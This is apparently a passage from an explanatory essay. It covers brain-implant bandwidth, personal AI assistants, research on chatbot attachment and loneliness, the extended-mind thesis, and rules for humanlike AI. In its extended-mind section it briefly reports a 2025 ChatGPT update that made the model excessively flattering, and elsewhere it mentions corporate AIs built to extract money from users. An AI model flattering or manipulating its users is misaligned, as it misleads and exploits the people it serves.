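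The next table gives rates for comparison. The typing and speech figures count each word as five bits, as Zheng and Meister do. The headband and mouse figures come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a test of a sensor worn on the forehead. Pointing tests calculate bits differently from language tests, so comparisons between the two are rough.

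| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with the headband | 0.3–0.5 |
| Pointing with Harrell's implant | 2.9 |
| Typing on a phone | 3 |
| Speaking through Harrell's implant | 4.7 |
| Pointing with a mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Fast typing | 10 |
| Conversation | 13 |
| Reading | 28–45 |

A healthy person who swapped a phone keyboard for dictation would therefore gain more than one who swapped it for Harrell's implant.

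The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister themselves list a study that put speech at 39 bits per second, and reading is faster still. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected, in an article by Zimmer (2024), that they leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He is right that the whole nervous system handles far more than 10 bits per second, but Musk wants to transmit thoughts, and the signals for unconscious balance are largely irrelevant to that goal.

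Although Angle runs the brain-computer interface company Paradromics, he argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that an implant that bypassed the body would not speed up the mind. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. In tests of perception and behaviour, people process fewer than 50, so the mind would be limiting the body. The 465 figure is too high, because an elbow's position largely determines where it can be a tenth of a second later, but even a fifth of it would exceed 50.

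The most serious gap in the evidence is that every measurement so far involves someone acting through an ordinary body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of inner plans or meanings could exist, and that only experiments can show how fast it is. He still expects the gains to shrink as electrodes are added, because a person has to choose what to express and confirm that the machine got it right, and a better implant does not help them choose faster.

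Jiang adds that a better implant could detect a word the user decided not to say, or an emotion they had not expressed. It would then collect more information about the user without the user communicating any faster.

### Knowledge in place of bandwidth

A machine with a good model of its user also needs less information from them. Choosing one restaurant out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. If an assistant has recorded that its user always goes to one of four, the choice takes two bits, and the user can make it five times faster at the same bandwidth. Smart's personality capture could therefore bring people and machines closer even if Zheng and Meister are right about the limit.

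Computers have been able to infer a lot about people for some time. In 2015 Wu Youyou and colleagues compared how well people and a computer could judge someone's personality, using questionnaires from more than 86,000 Facebook users. With ten of a person's "likes" the computer did better than a work colleague, and with about 300 it did better than a spouse. The study scored these judgments against the person's own questionnaire answers, so it measured how well the computer predicted those answers. Chatbots have richer material than likes because their users explain themselves in sentences. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, unless the user turns this off.

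The number of users is also growing fast. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 100 million in November 2023. Google reported 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app that same month. Many people use both, so adding the figures would count them twice.

Most of these people don't spend long with their chatbots. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, found that 700 million users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or fewer than four a day per user. In their sample, about 2% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. British adults, by comparison, spend about four and a half hours a day online, mostly on their phones. But these averages don't show how much heavy users talk to chatbots, and heavy users are the most likely to become attached.

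### Attachment

People can become attached to very simple machines. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT introduced ELIZA, a program that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. In Chou's notes, Smart mentions a $300 doll on sale in 2003 that would comfort a crying child.

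OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three chatbot formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything the participant liked). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

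The differences between the groups were mostly small. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent. Across all the groups, those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

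That last finding is the best known and the hardest to interpret. Participants chose how much to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one makes people lonelier.

Later trials filled some of these gaps:

- Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with mental health problems a purpose-built therapy chatbot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among people with depression who used the chatbot, a much larger drop than on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist.
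- Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users, in trials with 3,532 people. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. A month of regular use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.
- Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 new university students to spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a random fellow student or writing short diary entries. Texting a student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot worked no better than the diary.

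The therapy trial looks much more favourable partly because its chatbot was built for treatment and staff checked the messages, and partly because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens to people who confide in a machine for years.

### The dispute over personal AI

Smart thinks this closeness will be good for people if they control their AIs. He expects personal AIs to feel like natural extensions of their owners, and advises people to raise these AIs like children. An AI that knows its owner's values could act as a conscience, block unwanted advertisements and help its owner change. He also warns that many corporate AIs try to extract as much money from their users as they can, and that people who accept "spoon-fed" answers may lose the ability to think for themselves.

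The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that this extraction is the business model. Companies collect details of private life, use them to predict behaviour and sell the predictions to advertisers. Chatbots are moving in that direction. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements in December 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI says the advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it does not sell conversations to advertisers. Smart expects competition this decade to force companies to give users more control, but users who have spent years teaching one AI about themselves have a reason to tolerate a lot before leaving.

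There is also some evidence of lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but scored 17% worse in the exam than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm. Smart recommends tutors of that kind and says they make people stronger even when switched off. The trial supports the recommendation but not the claim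 about making people stronger, since students who had the hints did no better in the exam than those who had no chatbot.

### When a tool becomes part of a person

Smart's talk of extensions is more than a metaphor for some philosophers. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto looks it up. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They gave four conditions:

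1. Otto nearly always has the notebook and uses it whenever it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He trusts it automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They were less sure of the fourth, because people sometimes acquire beliefs without noticing.

A personal AI on someone's phone can easily meet the first two conditions. The third, automatic trust, conflicts with Smart's advice to consult competing AIs. Someone who follows that advice does not automatically trust their own AI when it matters most, so by this test the AI is more like an adviser than a memory.

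The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for an AI that its provider can alter. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company replaced the model that August, brought it back for paying users after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Each time, the assistant's behavior changed without its users' agreement, as if somebody had rewritten parts of Otto's notebook in his own handwriting.

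A defender of the extended mind could say that brains also change without their owners' consent. Illness, drugs and advertising all alter what people believe, and we do not conclude that their brains belong to someone else. That is a good reply if the question is only whether the AI takes part in a person's thinking, since an altered AI could still do so. But Clark and Chalmers also inferred from their view that if a tool is part of a person, interfering with it may be as serious as interfering with the person. This makes the provider's power more worrying, because a software update that would be a nuisance in an ordinary product could injure the user.

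A model that runs on its owner's device is much better protected, because nobody else can change it without access to the device. Smart says the best personal AIs today run this way. He expects them to move to providers' clouds, which would remove this protection.

Implanting a device in the body does not end the user's dependence on companies. Zheng and Meister describe people whose retinal implants were abandoned when the makers went out of business. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (November 2026) reported that a Neuralink participant could give commands to an agent based on Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI. The system is a prototype tested with one person, and Neuralink has not published its speed or accuracy. If such systems spread, patients with brain implants could still depend on a provider that can change the agent's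 software.

### Rules for humanlike AI

Governments have started to limit some kinds of closeness between people and machines. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or create dependence, and required them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the humanlike characters that users could create on their services.

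Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires such reminders at least every three hours for users the provider knows are children. Both laws also require providers to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

These rules count against the idea, implied by Smart's timetable, that growing intimacy is a fixed stage of development, because companies can withdraw a humanlike product when the law changes. It is less clear that reminders will do much, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to talk to it in private.
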